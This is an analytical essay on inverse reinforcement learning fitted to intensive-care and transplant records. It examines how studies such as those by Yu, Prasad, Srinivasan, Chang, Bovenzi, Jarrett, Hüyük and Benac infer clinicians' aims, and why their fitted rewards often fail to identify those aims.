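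A comprehension test checks whether people understood the options. Bernheim and colleagues had participants fill in the probability and payment for each outcome before choosing between a gamble and a certain sum. Those who did this correctly took the certain sum 75% of the time, compared with 67% for those who made errors, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the caution. A matching test checks for the same pattern in similar tasks without risk, where one option pays more. The pattern appeared there too, which suggests that the caution is a mistake. A confidence test discards choices that people felt unsure about. People were less confident when they took the gamble, so by that standard the mistake was too little caution.

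Bernheim and colleagues then found that the pattern in the risk-free tasks mostly faded once people understood that there was no risk, so the matching test had largely picked up confusion about the tasks. They also concluded that low confidence often meant only that people weren't sure the gamble would pay off. Enke and Graeber (2026) dispute this second conclusion in *A Note on "When Are Decisions Improvable?"*. They repeated the confidence questions with 206 people and added a follow-up question. In 74% of the cases where people gave not knowing the payout as their main reason for doubt, they said that it had made the best choice hard to work out. In the rest, they said they had been reporting doubt about the payout itself. Enke and Graeber also say that researchers never proposed confidence as a general detector of mistakes. Their result suggests that people understood the confidence question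 better than Bernheim and colleagues thought, though a person can find a choice hard and still get it right.

The comprehension test performed best, but it missed a substantial share of the wrong answers in the risk-free tasks, where arithmetic gave the right answer. The participants took part online, played for at most $30, and were shown the odds. The equivalent for a doctor would be to ask her, at the time of the decision, what she thought the patient's risk was and how she expected the treatment to change it.

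## Reward functions fitted to intensive-care records

Intensive-care databases don't record what a doctor expected when she chose a treatment. Researchers who apply inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to them therefore usually assume that doctors mostly choose well. Much of this work uses the MIMIC databases to study when doctors take a patient off a ventilator, or how much fluid and vasopressor they give when blood pressure is low.

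### From records to a reward function

Doctors usually sedate patients on a ventilator, which breathes for them through a tube in the windpipe. Leaving the tube in too long raises the risk of infection, but if doctors take it out too early, they may have to put it back. In *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing*, Yu, Liu and Zhao (2019) tried to infer how clinicians balance these risks.

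Yu and colleagues started with 8,860 adult admissions in MIMIC-III. They excluded patients who spent less than a day on the ventilator and patients who died in hospital, because deaths often have causes unrelated to ventilation or sedation. They then kept the 707 admissions in which doctors used the sedative propofol. But the doctors made their decisions without knowing who would survive, and excluding the deaths removes some of the decisions with the most at stake. Researchers therefore can't learn from the fitted reward how heavily clinicians weigh a patient's death.

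The next step is to turn each stay into a series of states and actions. Yu and colleagues used ten-minute steps and described the patient at each step with 13 numbers, including heart rate, blood oxygen, age and whether the ventilator was on. The doctor had eight possible actions, which combined two ventilator settings (on or off) with four levels of propofol dose. Hospitals measure some things, such as the acidity of arterial blood, only every few hours, so the researchers fitted a curve through each patient's measurements and read off a value for every step. The state at ten past three can therefore include an acidity estimated partly from a blood sample taken at five.

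Researchers also need to know how patients respond to treatment. Some build a model that predicts the patient's next state. Yu and colleagues instead estimated the long-run value of each action directly from the recorded steps. Both approaches are limited to treatments that doctors actually gave. Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, describe how this limit caused problems in a project where researchers wrote the reward by hand. The program lost points whenever a sepsis patient's organ-failure score was high, and it learned to recommend less aggressive treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors had treated such patients aggressively, so the records linked aggressive treatment with lost points and contained no untreated patients to show that the alternative was worse. Inverse reinforcement learning has to estimate the same responses,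 and if the estimates are wrong, a doctor who made a sensible choice can appear to have had some other aim.

The researchers must also propose a form for the reward. Yu and colleagues chose seven components based on earlier work and on the rules for removing breathing tubes at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania, then used the algorithm to find the weight of each component. A method like this can't reveal an aim that is missing from the list, such as sparing a patient distress or freeing a bed for someone else.

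The algorithm then repeatedly works out the best treatment in every state under the current weights, compares these treatments with what the doctors did, and adjusts the weights to bring the two closer.

Yu and colleagues first tried a version of this loop called apprenticeship learning. It adds up each component over a whole stay, for the doctors and for the candidate policy, and adjusts the weights until the totals match. The policy never converged. The researchers attributed this to the totals, which depended on how long patients stayed and how often doctors inserted and removed their tubes. Both varied with the patient's circumstances, the hospital's shortage of intensive-care beds and individual doctors' strategies, so the totals couldn't separate good decisions from bad ones.

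The study switched to Bayesian IRL, which compares decisions one at a time. This method starts by treating every set of weights as equally plausible, then uses the softmax rule to calculate how probable the recorded decisions would be under each set it tries. It favours the sets that make those decisions more probable. This version converged, but it still can't separate the effects of a bed shortage from those of a doctor's aims.

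### Different weights, nearly identical decisions

The inferred weights looked like a clear statement of priorities. Each of the seven would be 0.14 if the components counted equally.

| Component of the reward | Inferred weight |
|---|---|
| Heart rate, breathing rate and blood acidity within range | 0.26 |
| Sudden change in any of these (penalty) | 0.06 |
| Taking the patient off the ventilator | 0.18 |
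| Each further step off the ventilator | 0.12 |
| Oxygen measures out of range while off the ventilator (penalty) | 0.08 |
| Each further step on the ventilator | 0.28 |
| Putting the patient back on the ventilator (penalty) | 0.02 |

Yu and colleagues concluded that doctors care most about keeping vital signs within range and avoiding extra time on the ventilator. They tested the inferred reward weights on 141 admissions that were not used in training. The policy derived from these weights matched the doctors' decisions on both ventilator and sedative in 53.9% of steps, compared with 53.5% for a policy that weighted all seven reward components equally.

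A gap of 0.4 percentage points in 141 admissions is far too small to choose between two such different descriptions. Someone who believed that doctors weigh all seven components equally could cite the same records. Reward shaping is part of the reason different reward functions can fit the same decisions. Adding points for removing the tube, enlarging the penalty for putting it back, and subtracting a little for each step off the ventilator can leave the best decisions unchanged.

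Three sets of weights that the researchers drew at random fit the records poorly, matching only 14% to 24% of joint decisions. All three gave more weight to a further step off the ventilator than to a further step on it, which neither of the successful sets did. The records may therefore support only a rough inequality between two of the seven weights, not a full ranking.

Yu and colleagues describe the largest weight as a penalty for each extra hour on the ventilator, but their formula adds it as a positive number, which would make it a reward. It is therefore unclear whether the doctors were keen to get patients off the ventilator or content to leave them on it.

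The paper also concludes that doctors pay more attention to heart rate and breathing rate than to oxygen measures. This conclusion rests on how strongly each measurement influences the fitted policy. Age, heart rate and breathing rate had the most influence, but they also did when the weights were equal, so the ranking can't be evidence for the inferred weights.

Both successful policies matched more than 99% of the doctors' ventilator decisions, but a rule with no clinical goal could do about as well. Decisions were counted in ten-minute steps, and the test admissions averaged more than 1,000 steps each. If the ventilator went on or off twice during such a stay, a rule of always leaving it as it was would be right about 99.8% of the time. The sedative dose was harder to predict, with a match of 54.2% using the inferred weights and 53.9% using equal ones.

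Yu and colleagues also looked separately at patients who were intubated only once and passed their breathing tests. They called these the expert cases because they thought the doctors had made the best decisions in them. The inferred reward fit these cases worst, matching only 44.5% of sedative doses, compared with 63.4% for patients who were intubated more than once. Yu and colleagues suggest that experts' rewards are harder to recover.

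If many rewards fit, a researcher can report all of them. Prasad, Engelhardt and Doshi-Velez (2019), in *Defining Admissible Rewards for High-Confidence Policy Evaluation*, define a set of rewards that pass two tests. The first is consistency with past practice. Each reward implies a best policy, and the estimated value of that policy, *V*, must be close to the value of what the doctors did, *V*<sub>doctors</sub>:

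$$\frac{V_{\text{doctors}}}{1+\varepsilon} \;\le\; V \;\le\; \frac{V_{\text{doctors}}}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

The second is that the records must contain enough similar decisions to estimate *V* with confidence.

Prasad and colleagues applied this method to 6,883 ventilated admissions in MIMIC-III, again including only patients who left hospital successfully. The reward had three penalties: for more than 48 hours on the ventilator, for reinserting the breathing tube, and for abnormal vital signs while off the ventilator. Most of the admissible weightings gave the third penalty a large share of the weight, which favours caution about removing the tube. This fits the researchers' remark that clinicians tend to underestimate how ready patients are to come off the ventilator. They suggest that the admissible set can reveal such a bias, but it can't show whether the doctors misjudged the patients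 or cared more about avoiding a crisis.

The set of admissible rewards was also wide. With ε at 0.9, the value they used, a policy could be worth anything from about half to ten times as much as the doctors' own under the formula. An algorithm that looks for the nearest admissible reward gave very different answers depending on where it started. Starting from a reward that penalised only long ventilation, it ended with weights of 0.82, 0.13 and 0.05. Starting from one that penalised only abnormal vital signs, it ended with 0.25, −0.06 and 0.68. Taken literally, the −0.06 is a small bonus for having to put the breathing tube back, an outcome doctors try to avoid.

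The second test measures how much evidence the recorded stays provide about a policy, which has no bearing on whether doctors share the policy's aims. A policy that penalised only long ventilation would have departed so far from practice that the records provided only as much evidence about it as two stays would. The adjusted weights raised this to 13 stays. That is a good reason to prefer them when designing a reward for software, as Prasad and colleagues were.

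### Rewards a doctor can read

Yu's reward is a simple sum of seven components, but doctors' aims may not combine so simply. In *Truly Batch Apprenticeship Learning with Deep Successor Features*, Lee, Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez (2019) used a neural network to learn the components instead. Their data covered 17,898 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, with four-hour steps and five levels of vasopressor dose. The policy derived from their fitted reward matched the doctors' dose 79% of the time.

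They had started the algorithm from a second network that imitated the doctors without using a reward function, and that network already matched 80% of the doctors' decisions. The method didn't converge without this starting point. The records cover only the kinds of decisions that doctors made, so the algorithm can't evaluate a policy that behaves very differently, and its errors accumulate. Starting from imitation solves this problem, but it also means that most of the agreement with the doctors was present before the algorithm had inferred any of their aims.

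The fitted reward gave points for a high dose when blood pressure was low, heart rate was high or platelet count was low, and for no drug when blood pressure and platelet count were stable. Clinical experts found this sensible. However, the reward nearly restates the treatment rule, because it rewards giving the drug rather than achieving what the drug was meant to achieve.

In *Interpretable Batch IRL to Extract Clinician Goals in ICU Hypotension Management*, Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez (2020) made the reward depend only on the patient's condition. They studied 16,502 patients in MIMIC-III, in half-hour steps, with five levels each of fluid and vasopressor. Their method, adversarial IRL, trains two programs against each other. One chooses treatments, and the other learns to distinguish those choices from the doctors'. The first program scores higher when the second classifies its choices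 as a doctor's, so its choices gradually become more like the doctors'. The researchers then separate what the second program has learned into a reward for the patient's condition and a shaping term.

Outcomes under a new treatment were predicted by looking up similar patients in the records who had received it. This keeps the predictions realistic, but it works only if the records contain such patients.

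The researchers fitted two versions of the reward. One was a flexible neural network that nobody could interpret. For the interpretable version, they interviewed intensive-care doctors, who said they thought of a measurement as acceptable or worrying rather than as a point on a continuous scale. This version therefore sorted blood pressure, heart rate, urine output, creatinine (a sign of kidney trouble) and lactate (a sign that tissues lack oxygen) into low, medium and high. The algorithm chose the cut-offs and assigned a reward to each of the 243 combinations, with a penalty that pushed most rewards towards zero. About 73 combinations ended up with a non-trivial reward.

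The initial imitation network matched 73.7% of the doctors' decisions in patients held back for testing, compared with 71.1% for the flexible reward and 64.4% for the readable one. The readable reward might still be the better description of what doctors want, since a person can pursue simple aims and deviate from them for reasons that five measurements don't capture. Most of the misses came at high doses, where Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez suspect that doctors were responding to other factors.

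A practising intensivist reviewed the readable reward. He agreed with its main pattern, which favoured higher blood pressure and more urine, and confirmed that these were the goals of giving vasopressors and fluid. The cut-off for low urine output matched his own. The cut-off for low blood pressure, about 47 mm Hg, was lower than he expected, but it made sense to him because a doctor might act at 55 to prevent a fall to 47. He also thought the trends for heart rate, lactate and creatinine were consistent with better health.

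The rewards in the middle of the scale were less convincing. Some penalised a bad creatinine level more than a bad blood pressure, which made little sense to him because vasopressors and fluid can do much more for blood pressure than for creatinine. The researchers suspected an artefact of the imperfect fit. When they ran the method again, the combinations with the highest and lowest rewards stayed much the same, but the order of those in the middle changed.

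The reward's extremes are more trustworthy than its middle range, which varied from run to run, but they show only that doctors prefer stable patients to patients in shock. The hard decisions involve trade-offs between moderately bad conditions, such as accepting a lower blood pressure to protect a weak heart, and these fall in the middle range. The intensivist also saw only this one model's reward, so the review can't show whether he would have approved of another that fitted the records equally well. He said that it increased his confidence in choosing a reward for treatment software, which is a more modest use than inferring his colleagues' preferences.

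### A test where the answer is known

Doctors usually start a vasopressor with the blood pressure they hope to see in an hour or two in mind. *Extracting Expert's Goals by What-if Interpretable Modeling* (Chang, Adam and colleagues, 2021) incorporates this focus on expected outcomes into adversarial IRL by basing the reward on the patient's predicted next state under each treatment.

Such predictions are hard to make from hospital records because sicker patients get more treatment and also do worse. Chang and colleagues corrected for this by weighting each recorded step by how common the treatment was overall, divided by how likely doctors were to give it to that particular patient. Suppose doctors give a high dose in 10% of all steps, but in 50% of steps with very ill patients and 2% of steps with mildly ill ones. A high-dose step then gets a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 if the patient was very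 ill and 0.1/0.02 = 5 if the patient was mildly ill. After weighting, the treated patients resemble the whole group. The correction works only if the records include everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. Treating the predictions as the doctor's own also assumes that the doctor expects each treatment to have the effects the model predicts.

The study compared two forms of reward. In one, the reward changes linearly with each measurement, so a higher blood pressure is either always better or always worse. In the other, the reward follows a separate curve for each measurement, which can peak in the middle. Doctors usually want a patient's measurements to stay within a range, and only the second form can represent that preference.

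Chang and colleagues first tested both in a sepsis simulator, where they chose the true reward and could check the fitted one against it. The simulator has 1,440 possible patient states and three treatments that a doctor can turn on or off. Simulated doctors who always acted optimally generated 5,000 courses of care. The distance in the table measures how far the fitted reward was from the true one, after rescaling.

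| True reward | Discount factor | Fitted reward | Points earned (simulated doctors) | Distance from true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curved | 0.9 | Curves | −0.894 (−0.883) | 0.282 |
| Curved | 0.9 | Straight lines | −6.449 (−0.883) | 0.471 |
| Straight | 0.9 | Curves | 1.682 (1.708) | 0.073 |
| Straight | 0.9 | Straight lines | 1.698 (1.708) | 0.016 |
| Straight | 0.5 | Curves | 0.344 (0.345) | 0.195 |
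| Straight | 0.5 | Straight lines | 0.343 (0.345) | 0.343 |

Straight lines failed badly when the true reward was curved, as expected. In the last row, where straight lines were the correct form, the resulting policy scored within 1% of the best possible. More worryingly, the fitted reward still gave the slope for blood glucose the wrong sign, so it misdescribed what the simulated doctors wanted.

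The conditions were also very favourable, because the simulated doctors never made mistakes and the method had exact information about how patients would respond. A method that fails under these conditions is unlikely to be reliable on a real ward, and even one that succeeds may fail there, because real doctors err and their records are incomplete.

Chang and colleagues then studied 9,404 intensive-care stays in MIMIC-III, divided into two-hour steps, with four levels each of fluid and vasopressor. The linear reward matched 74.8% of the doctors' decisions and the nonlinear one 74.7%, but the two often implied opposite preferences. The linear reward implied that doctors treating low blood pressure preferred lower systolic pressure and deeper coma. Its policy gave only fluid, yet matched about as many decisions as the nonlinear reward's policy.

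This is because the method, like the earlier ones, keeps its policy close to plain imitation of the doctors in the first part of training. When Chang and colleagues removed this restraint from the curved version, its action-matching score fell from 74.7% to 12.9%. They warn that the restraint alone can give a policy a high score, whatever its reward function looks like. Action matching also tests the policy only in states that the doctors' own decisions led to. A policy that made one bad choice on a real ward would soon face patients in conditions that the test never covered.

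The curves looked much more clinically plausible. The reward rose as mean arterial pressure climbed past 65 mm Hg and fell after 100, and it dropped sharply once lactate passed 2. A few features were clearly wrong, such as a high reward for a systolic pressure of around 200 and for a heart rate of 20. Chang and colleagues judged the curves mainly against clinical guidelines, normal ranges, and a reward that clinicians had designed for the same task.

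This comparison has the same weakness as the intensivist's review. Both can reveal absurdities that action matching misses, such as a preference for coma, but a reward passes either check by resembling good medicine. If the doctors on a ward avoided vasopressors because the drugs made more work for the nurses, a reward that captured this would look like an error to a reviewer, while a textbook reward would pass. Of these checks, only the simulation compares a fitted reward with the true one, and it did not involve real doctors.

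### Discarding the decisions that don't fit

All of these methods treat the recorded decisions as close to the best available. Bovenzi, Carmel and colleagues (2024), in *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care*, relaxed this assumption by fitting a reward function twice. They first fitted it to every patient, to represent the consensus among the doctors. They then discarded the half of the patients' courses of care whose decisions departed furthest from that consensus, and fitted the reward function again to the rest. They used MIMIC-IV records of 4,488 patients with low blood pressure and 6,224 with sepsis, and sorted the patients' conditions into 200 states for each disease.

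The ranking takes the difference between the reward expected from the best choice and the reward expected from the doctor's choice, and averages it over the stay. If one decision in ten falls short of the best by 0.5 and the others match it, the average difference is 0.05. If every decision falls short by 0.1, the average is 0.1 and the stay ranks lower, so many small departures can count for more than one large one. The calculation uses only the state expected immediately after each decision, so it would penalize a doctor who accepted a short-term decline for a longer-term improvement.

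Discarding the low-ranked half changed the second reward mainly at the bottom of the scale. Among patients with low blood pressure, the average level of the liver enzyme ALT in the 25 lowest-reward states rose from 400 to 813 units per litre. High ALT is a sign of liver damage, so the lowest-reward states now represented sicker patients. When Bovenzi and colleagues instead discarded half the stays at random, the average rose by only 6%, so the larger rise was due to which stays were removed, not just how many.

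It is less clear that the method had found bad decisions. Hospital death rates did not differ significantly between patients whose care the researchers discarded and those whose care they kept (*p* = 0.29 for low blood pressure and 0.51 for sepsis). Bovenzi and colleagues reply, fairly, that death is a crude measure and that patients start out in different conditions. But the study includes no other outcome that is independent of the fitted reward. Patients in the lowest-ranked stays tended to end up in worse states, but the researchers used the same kind of reward to define "worse".

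Some of the fitted rewards are also hard to believe. Patients in the 25 highest-reward sepsis states after the second fit were all breathing pure oxygen, which doctors normally reserve for people whose lungs are failing. The lowest-reward states averaged 94% oxygen, so these high levels may reflect how the researchers coded the data or filled in missing values more than they reflect clinicians' preferences.

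The study also found that, among patients with low blood pressure, Black patients stood to gain more from consensus treatment than White patients did. The difference was about 0.01 on a scale where the reward of a state runs from −1 to 1 (*p* = 0.026). The paper's introduction reports this finding for the sepsis patients, but its results and discussion report it for those with low blood pressure. The gain is in fitted reward, not health, so it shows that Black patients' treatment departed further from the consensus, as measured by the reward function fitted to that consensus. Whether they received worse care depends on whether the consensus treatment was right for them.

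Bovenzi and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes a clear consensus and that a poor first fit could lead it to discard good decisions. With a cut-off of one half, half of all care will also look suboptimal, however well the doctors performed. And a doctor may have departed from her colleagues because she knew something that was not in the chart. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this possibility.

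More recent work on the same databases tends to rely less on what doctors did. *Smart Imitator* (Perera, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied 12,305 sepsis patients in MIMIC-IV, using rules written with clinical experts to recognise bad decisions. Under the simpler rule, a treatment counts as bad if the patient's organ-failure score then rises, lactate reaches at least 4 and is still rising, and mean blood pressure is below 70 or above 80. A treatment can therefore count as bad even if the patient would have deteriorated under any treatment, so a second rule compares each result with the average for similar patients.

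Perera and colleagues then trained one policy to imitate the bad decisions, another to imitate the remaining decisions while avoiding the bad ones, and a third on an even mixture of the two. They fitted a reward that ranks the three policies in the intended order, and used it to train a final treatment policy. They estimated that 11.9% of patients would die under this policy, compared with 14.8% under the best competing method and 21.4% under the doctors' own decisions. These estimates come from old records, in which few doctors had treated patients as the new policy would, so the effective sample for judging the policy was only 860 decisions, about 2% of the 37,915 in the test data.

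The researchers' rules determined the order of the three policies, so the reward reflects the researchers' aims and is little evidence of what the doctors wanted, even if the policy would save lives. Tan and colleagues also look beyond the doctors' actions, and learn their sepsis reward from clinical narratives. Other developers still write the reward themselves. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, builds simulated sepsis patients from MIMIC-III and scores treatments by a smoothed version of the organ-failure score.

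## Models that allow for mistaken beliefs, limits and missing information

Perera and colleagues used rules written with clinical experts to decide which sepsis treatments were bad. A researcher can go further and write down the whole reward function in advance, then estimate how doctors' decisions fall short of it. She can also assume that the doctors chose well but knew something the records leave out, or that a rule or a shortage kept them from giving the treatment they wanted. Each approach drops part of the usual assumption that doctors freely choose the best treatment and that the records contain everything they knew. But a researcher can't separate a doctor's aims from errors using choices alone, so each approach must replace what it drops with a new assumption.

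### Fixing the reward and estimating the bias

In *Inverse Decision Modeling*, Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021) point out that an investigator can often specify what a doctor ought to aim for. In diagnosis, for instance, the investigator can define a reward with a penalty for each test and each wrong diagnosis. Jarrett and colleagues hold this reward fixed as a standard and estimate the doctor's flexibility, optimism and adaptivity from her decisions.

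Flexibility is how consistently the doctor picks the higher-value action rather than a default, such as a baseline guideline. It works much like β in the softmax rule.

Optimism is a bias in what the doctor believes. The evidence usually leaves several versions of the world open, and an optimistic doctor leans towards those in which her plan works out well:

$$\text{weight she gives a version} \;\propto\; \text{its plausibility on the evidence} \times e^{K/b}.$$

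Here *K* is the value of her plan if that version is true, and *b* sets the strength of the bias. Suppose a test's accuracy is equally likely to be 60% or 80%, and ordering the test is worth two points more if its accuracy is 80%. A doctor with *b* = 1.25 acts as if the chance of the higher accuracy were 83%. With *b* = 1,000 she puts it at almost exactly 50%, so a large *b* means she is neutral.

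Adaptivity is how readily a doctor changes her view of the patient. In the model, a doctor with low adaptivity incurs a penalty for each surprising change of mind, so she may stop testing early even though she reads every result correctly.

Jarrett and colleagues tried this on a simulated diagnosis task. A patient is equally likely to be diseased or healthy, and each test is right 70% of the time. At every step the doctor can order another test, which loses one point, or stop and give a diagnosis, which gains 10 points if right and loses 36 if wrong. Future points are discounted by 5% per step. After two positive tests in a row the chance of disease is 84%, and after three it is 93%. Stopping after two is worth about 2.9 points on average and testing again is worth about 3.2, so an unbiased doctor waits for the third.

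In a simulation, two biased doctors tended to stop testing after the second result. One was optimistic and treated each result as more informative than it was. The other read the results correctly but had low adaptivity, so she demanded less evidence. Ordinary IRL allows for neither bias, so it attributed the early stopping to the doctors' values. It estimated that the optimistic doctor considered a wrong diagnosis 2.70 times as bad as a right one was good, and that the other doctor's ratio was 2.60. Both estimates had a margin of about 0.3, so they didn't distinguish the doctors. Both were also too low, since the simulation used a ratio of 3.6.

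With the ratio fixed at 3.6, Jarrett and colleagues used a Bayesian method to infer the doctors' biases from 1,000 simulated courses of testing. The method returns a posterior, a distribution showing how plausible each value of the bias is given the decisions. The joint posterior for optimism and adaptivity indicated a different bias in each doctor. In a separate test, the method also distinguished three levels of flexibility.

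This method improves on ordinary IRL, but the researchers gave it the correct reward and generated the decisions from the same family of biases that it estimates. Suppose an unbiased doctor loses 27 points for a wrong diagnosis, not 36. Stopping after two positive tests is then worth about 4.3 points to her and testing again about 3.9, so she is right to stop. An investigator who fixed the loss at 36 would have to call her biased. The method can measure how a doctor departs from a standard, but the investigator has to justify the standard some other way. Jarrett and colleagues acknowledge this, calling their estimates an "as-if" interpretation of behaviour and making no claim about how clinicians actually think.

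Jarrett and colleagues also applied the method to 1,737 patients in the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a study that recorded clinical data every six months. The decision was whether to order a brain scan. In their scoring, a scan subtracts one point, and reaching more than 90% certainty about the patient's condition adds 2.5. The value of *b* was 3.86 for all patients together, but 602 for patients with a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's, 921 for women and 2,265 for patients over 75. They conclude that clinicians were less optimistic about these groups, which fits medical knowledge of the risks.

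However, the differences between the three groups mean very little. In the example with two possible test accuracies, a *b* of 3.86 would move the doctor's estimate from 50% to 63%, while 602 and 2,265 would both leave it within a tenth of a percentage point of 50%. The contrast with patients as a whole is larger, but it assumes that certainty is worth 2.5 points for everyone, and a clinician might reasonably value it more for a high-risk patient. ADNI is also a research study, so its protocol may have determined when some patients were scanned.

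*Explaining by Imitating* (2023) applies a related model, INTERPOLE, to the same patients. INTERPOLE reconstructs how the clinician's belief about a patient shifted from visit to visit and finds the boundary in those beliefs at which the clinician's decision changes. It doesn't estimate a reward function. For one typical patient with normal function, the reconstructed belief stayed mostly on the boundary. An auditor could use this kind of reconstruction to ask why a clinician didn't order a scan after a worrying result. But ADNI's records don't include what the clinicians believed, so the beliefs are also inferred.

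### Practice that changes over time

A doctor may also be wrong about how treatments work in general, and learn from experience. Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2021) model this for liver transplants in *Inverse Contextual Bandits*. When a liver becomes available, the decision-maker scores each patient on the waiting list and usually picks one with a high score. The score is a weighted sum of eight features, including age, blood-group mismatch and several laboratory results. The weights represent the decision-maker's current beliefs about what makes a transplant worthwhile, which are revised after seeing how each transplant went.

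The records show the patients and the choices, but not the beliefs or how satisfied anyone was with the results. Hüyük and colleagues wrote two algorithms to deal with this missing information. One assumes the decision-maker learns by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence. The other assumes only that the weights change smoothly over time.

They tested the smooth and Bayesian versions on simulated decision-makers choosing among real patients, so they could compare the estimated weights with the true ones. When a decision-maker learned the right weights all at once, as might happen when a new guideline comes out, the average error was 0.150 for the smooth version. The Bayesian version's error was 0.234, barely better than the 0.238 from guessing equal weights throughout. The Bayesian version did best when the decision-maker learned by Bayes' rule, with errors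 of 0.12 to 0.14, compared with 0.21 to 0.25 for ordinary IRL, which assumes the weights never change. A researcher studying real doctors doesn't know which way the doctors learn.

Hüyük and colleagues then applied the smooth version to US liver transplants from 1995 to 2020. In 2000, creatinine and INR (a measure of blood clotting) were among the least important features. Both became much more important during the 2000s, lost importance towards the end of that decade, and gained it again from 2015. This pattern fits the history of the MELD score, although the algorithm had no information about that history. MELD measures the severity of liver disease and gives heavy weight to both features. It came into use in 2002. Over time more patients received priority through exceptions to it, and in 2015 an official cap limited those exceptions.

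The match is good evidence that the algorithm can detect when practice changes, but weaker evidence about beliefs. MELD affects which patients get priority, so a surgeon who thought the score was foolish might still have had to follow it. The model would represent the effect of that constraint as learning. It would do the same with a change in values, because it holds the decision-maker's aims fixed while knowledge improves. Hüyük and colleagues say that their method doesn't identify anyone's real intentions. They offer it as a way to find changes worth investigating, such as the rise in the importance of bilirubin, another component of MELD, which didn't happen until 2008.

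### The smallest amount of missing information

Doctors who choose correctly can appear to make mistakes if the record omits information they used. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a May 2026 paper by Leo Benac and colleagues, gives an example. Treatment A is best for patients with low blood pressure, and treatment B is best for those with high blood pressure. A quarter of patients have low blood pressure, and doctors always choose correctly. If the dataset leaves out blood pressure, ordinary IRL will infer that B is the better treatment and that doctors choose wrongly 25% of the time.

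The same data are also consistent with doctors who are never wrong and a record that is missing information. Benac and colleagues assume this explanation and ask how much information would have to be missing for the doctors' decisions to look close to optimal.

To measure this, they allow the reward function to differ a little from one patient's stay to the next. The difference is called a perturbation. For a patient in recorded condition *x* during stay *n*, the reward for treatment *a* is

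$$r_n(x,a) = \bar r(x,a) + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \kappa(x,\mu_k)\, z_{n,k,a}.$$

The first term is a reward shared by every stay. The points μ<sub>1</sub> to μ<sub>K</sub> are typical patient conditions, and κ is close to 1 when *x* is near one of them and falls towards 0 further away. Each *z* is a bonus or penalty for one treatment, near one typical condition, during one stay. The size of the perturbation is the sum of the absolute values of *z* for a stay.

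The algorithm first sets every *z* to zero and fits the shared reward, which is ordinary IRL. It then freezes that reward and adjusts the *z* values so that the decisions look closer to optimal, while a penalty keeps most *z* values near zero. A second penalty stops the algorithm from improving its predictions without using the perturbations. If the reward weren't frozen, the algorithm could use perturbations to explain decisions that the recorded data already explain.

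Benac and colleagues tested the method on simulated navigation, simulated chemotherapy and MIMIC-IV records of patients with low blood pressure. They hid different amounts of information each time. The navigation figures cover only decisions where the hidden fact matters.

| Task | Hidden from the model | Decisions matched by ordinary IRL | Matched with perturbations | Average perturbation size |
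|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, one choice | One fact | 67.9% | 99.6% | 1.2 |
| Navigation, two linked choices | One fact | 59.6% | 98.4% | 1.1 |
| Navigation, two separate choices | Two facts | 59.4% | 97.1% | 2.7 |
| Chemotherapy | One weak predictor | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
| Chemotherapy | Drug level and growing tumour tissue | 91.7% | 97.2% | 0.91 |
| Chemotherapy | Everything except the month | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
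| Low blood pressure | Nothing the researchers had selected | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.6 |
| Low blood pressure | Everything except time and weak predictors | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.6 |
| Low blood pressure | Everything except time | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.7 |

In the navigation results, which are the most persuasive, one hidden fact produced a perturbation of about the same size whether it affected one choice or two, and two hidden facts produced a perturbation more than twice as large. In the hospital data, adding weak predictors barely changed the perturbation's size, while adding all the selected measurements cut it by more than half. The measure therefore responds mainly to information that matters for the decision.

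It is harder to say what the remaining 5.6 consists of. In the blood-pressure example, ordinary IRL gives treatment A a 25% chance for every patient. With the softmax setting the researchers used, the method has to add about one point to A's reward to raise that chance to 90% for one patient. It would have to add the same amount if the patient's pressure were high and the doctor gave A out of habit, because she misread the chart, or because she cared more than her colleagues about a side effect of B. The perturbation measures how far a decision departs from the shared pattern, whatever the reason.

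The perturbations are also very flexible. In the hospital data, each stay has 30 typical conditions and four possible treatments, so its perturbation has 120 adjustable numbers. The 1,684 stays contain about 100,000 hourly records, or roughly 59 decisions each. The model therefore has about twice as many adjustable numbers as decisions for each stay, though the penalty shrinks many of those numbers. Benac and colleagues note that a perturbation could match every decision by encoding the whole sequence of treatments. They fitted each stay's perturbation to that stay's own decisions, so part of the rise in matching from 63.2% to 89.4% is expected from adding so many numbers.

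The simulations can't settle the matter either, because all the simulated experts were close to optimal. Nobody knows what size the method would give for doctors who had complete records but made systematic mistakes. The chemotherapy test always leaves some information out of the model, so there is also no baseline with complete information. The 0.54 for hiding the weakest predictor might be mostly noise, since Benac and colleagues ran each experiment on one set of decisions and report no error bars.

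They claim that if the doctors were near-optimal, at least roughly this much information must be missing. This helps someone decide how far to trust a dataset, but it isn't evidence that the doctors were near-optimal.

### Mistakes or missing information

The pruning study by Bovenzi and colleagues makes the opposite assumption about the same kind of decision. It treats departures from the consensus as errors and discards them. Both studies used data from MIMIC-IV patients with low blood pressure, and Benac and Finale Doshi-Velez worked on both. If a doctor gives no treatment where most colleagues would give a vasopressor, that decision lowers the patient's rank in the first study and enlarges the perturbation in the second.

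Some of the departures in the pruning study probably reflect information its model lacked. For sepsis, the model described patients by only five measurements: heart rate, blood pressure, breathing rate, temperature and oxygen supply, so a doctor who responded to a high lactate would appear to ignore the consensus. For low blood pressure, the model used 14 measurements but left out age. Bovenzi and colleagues found that single patients stood to gain more from consensus treatment than married ones, by 0.014 on the scale of −1 to 1, and suggest that a spouse can push for better care. But if single patients were younger and doctors treated younger patients differently for good reasons, the study would have found the same gap. The researchers raise age as a possible explanation when they compare single patients with widowed and divorced ones.

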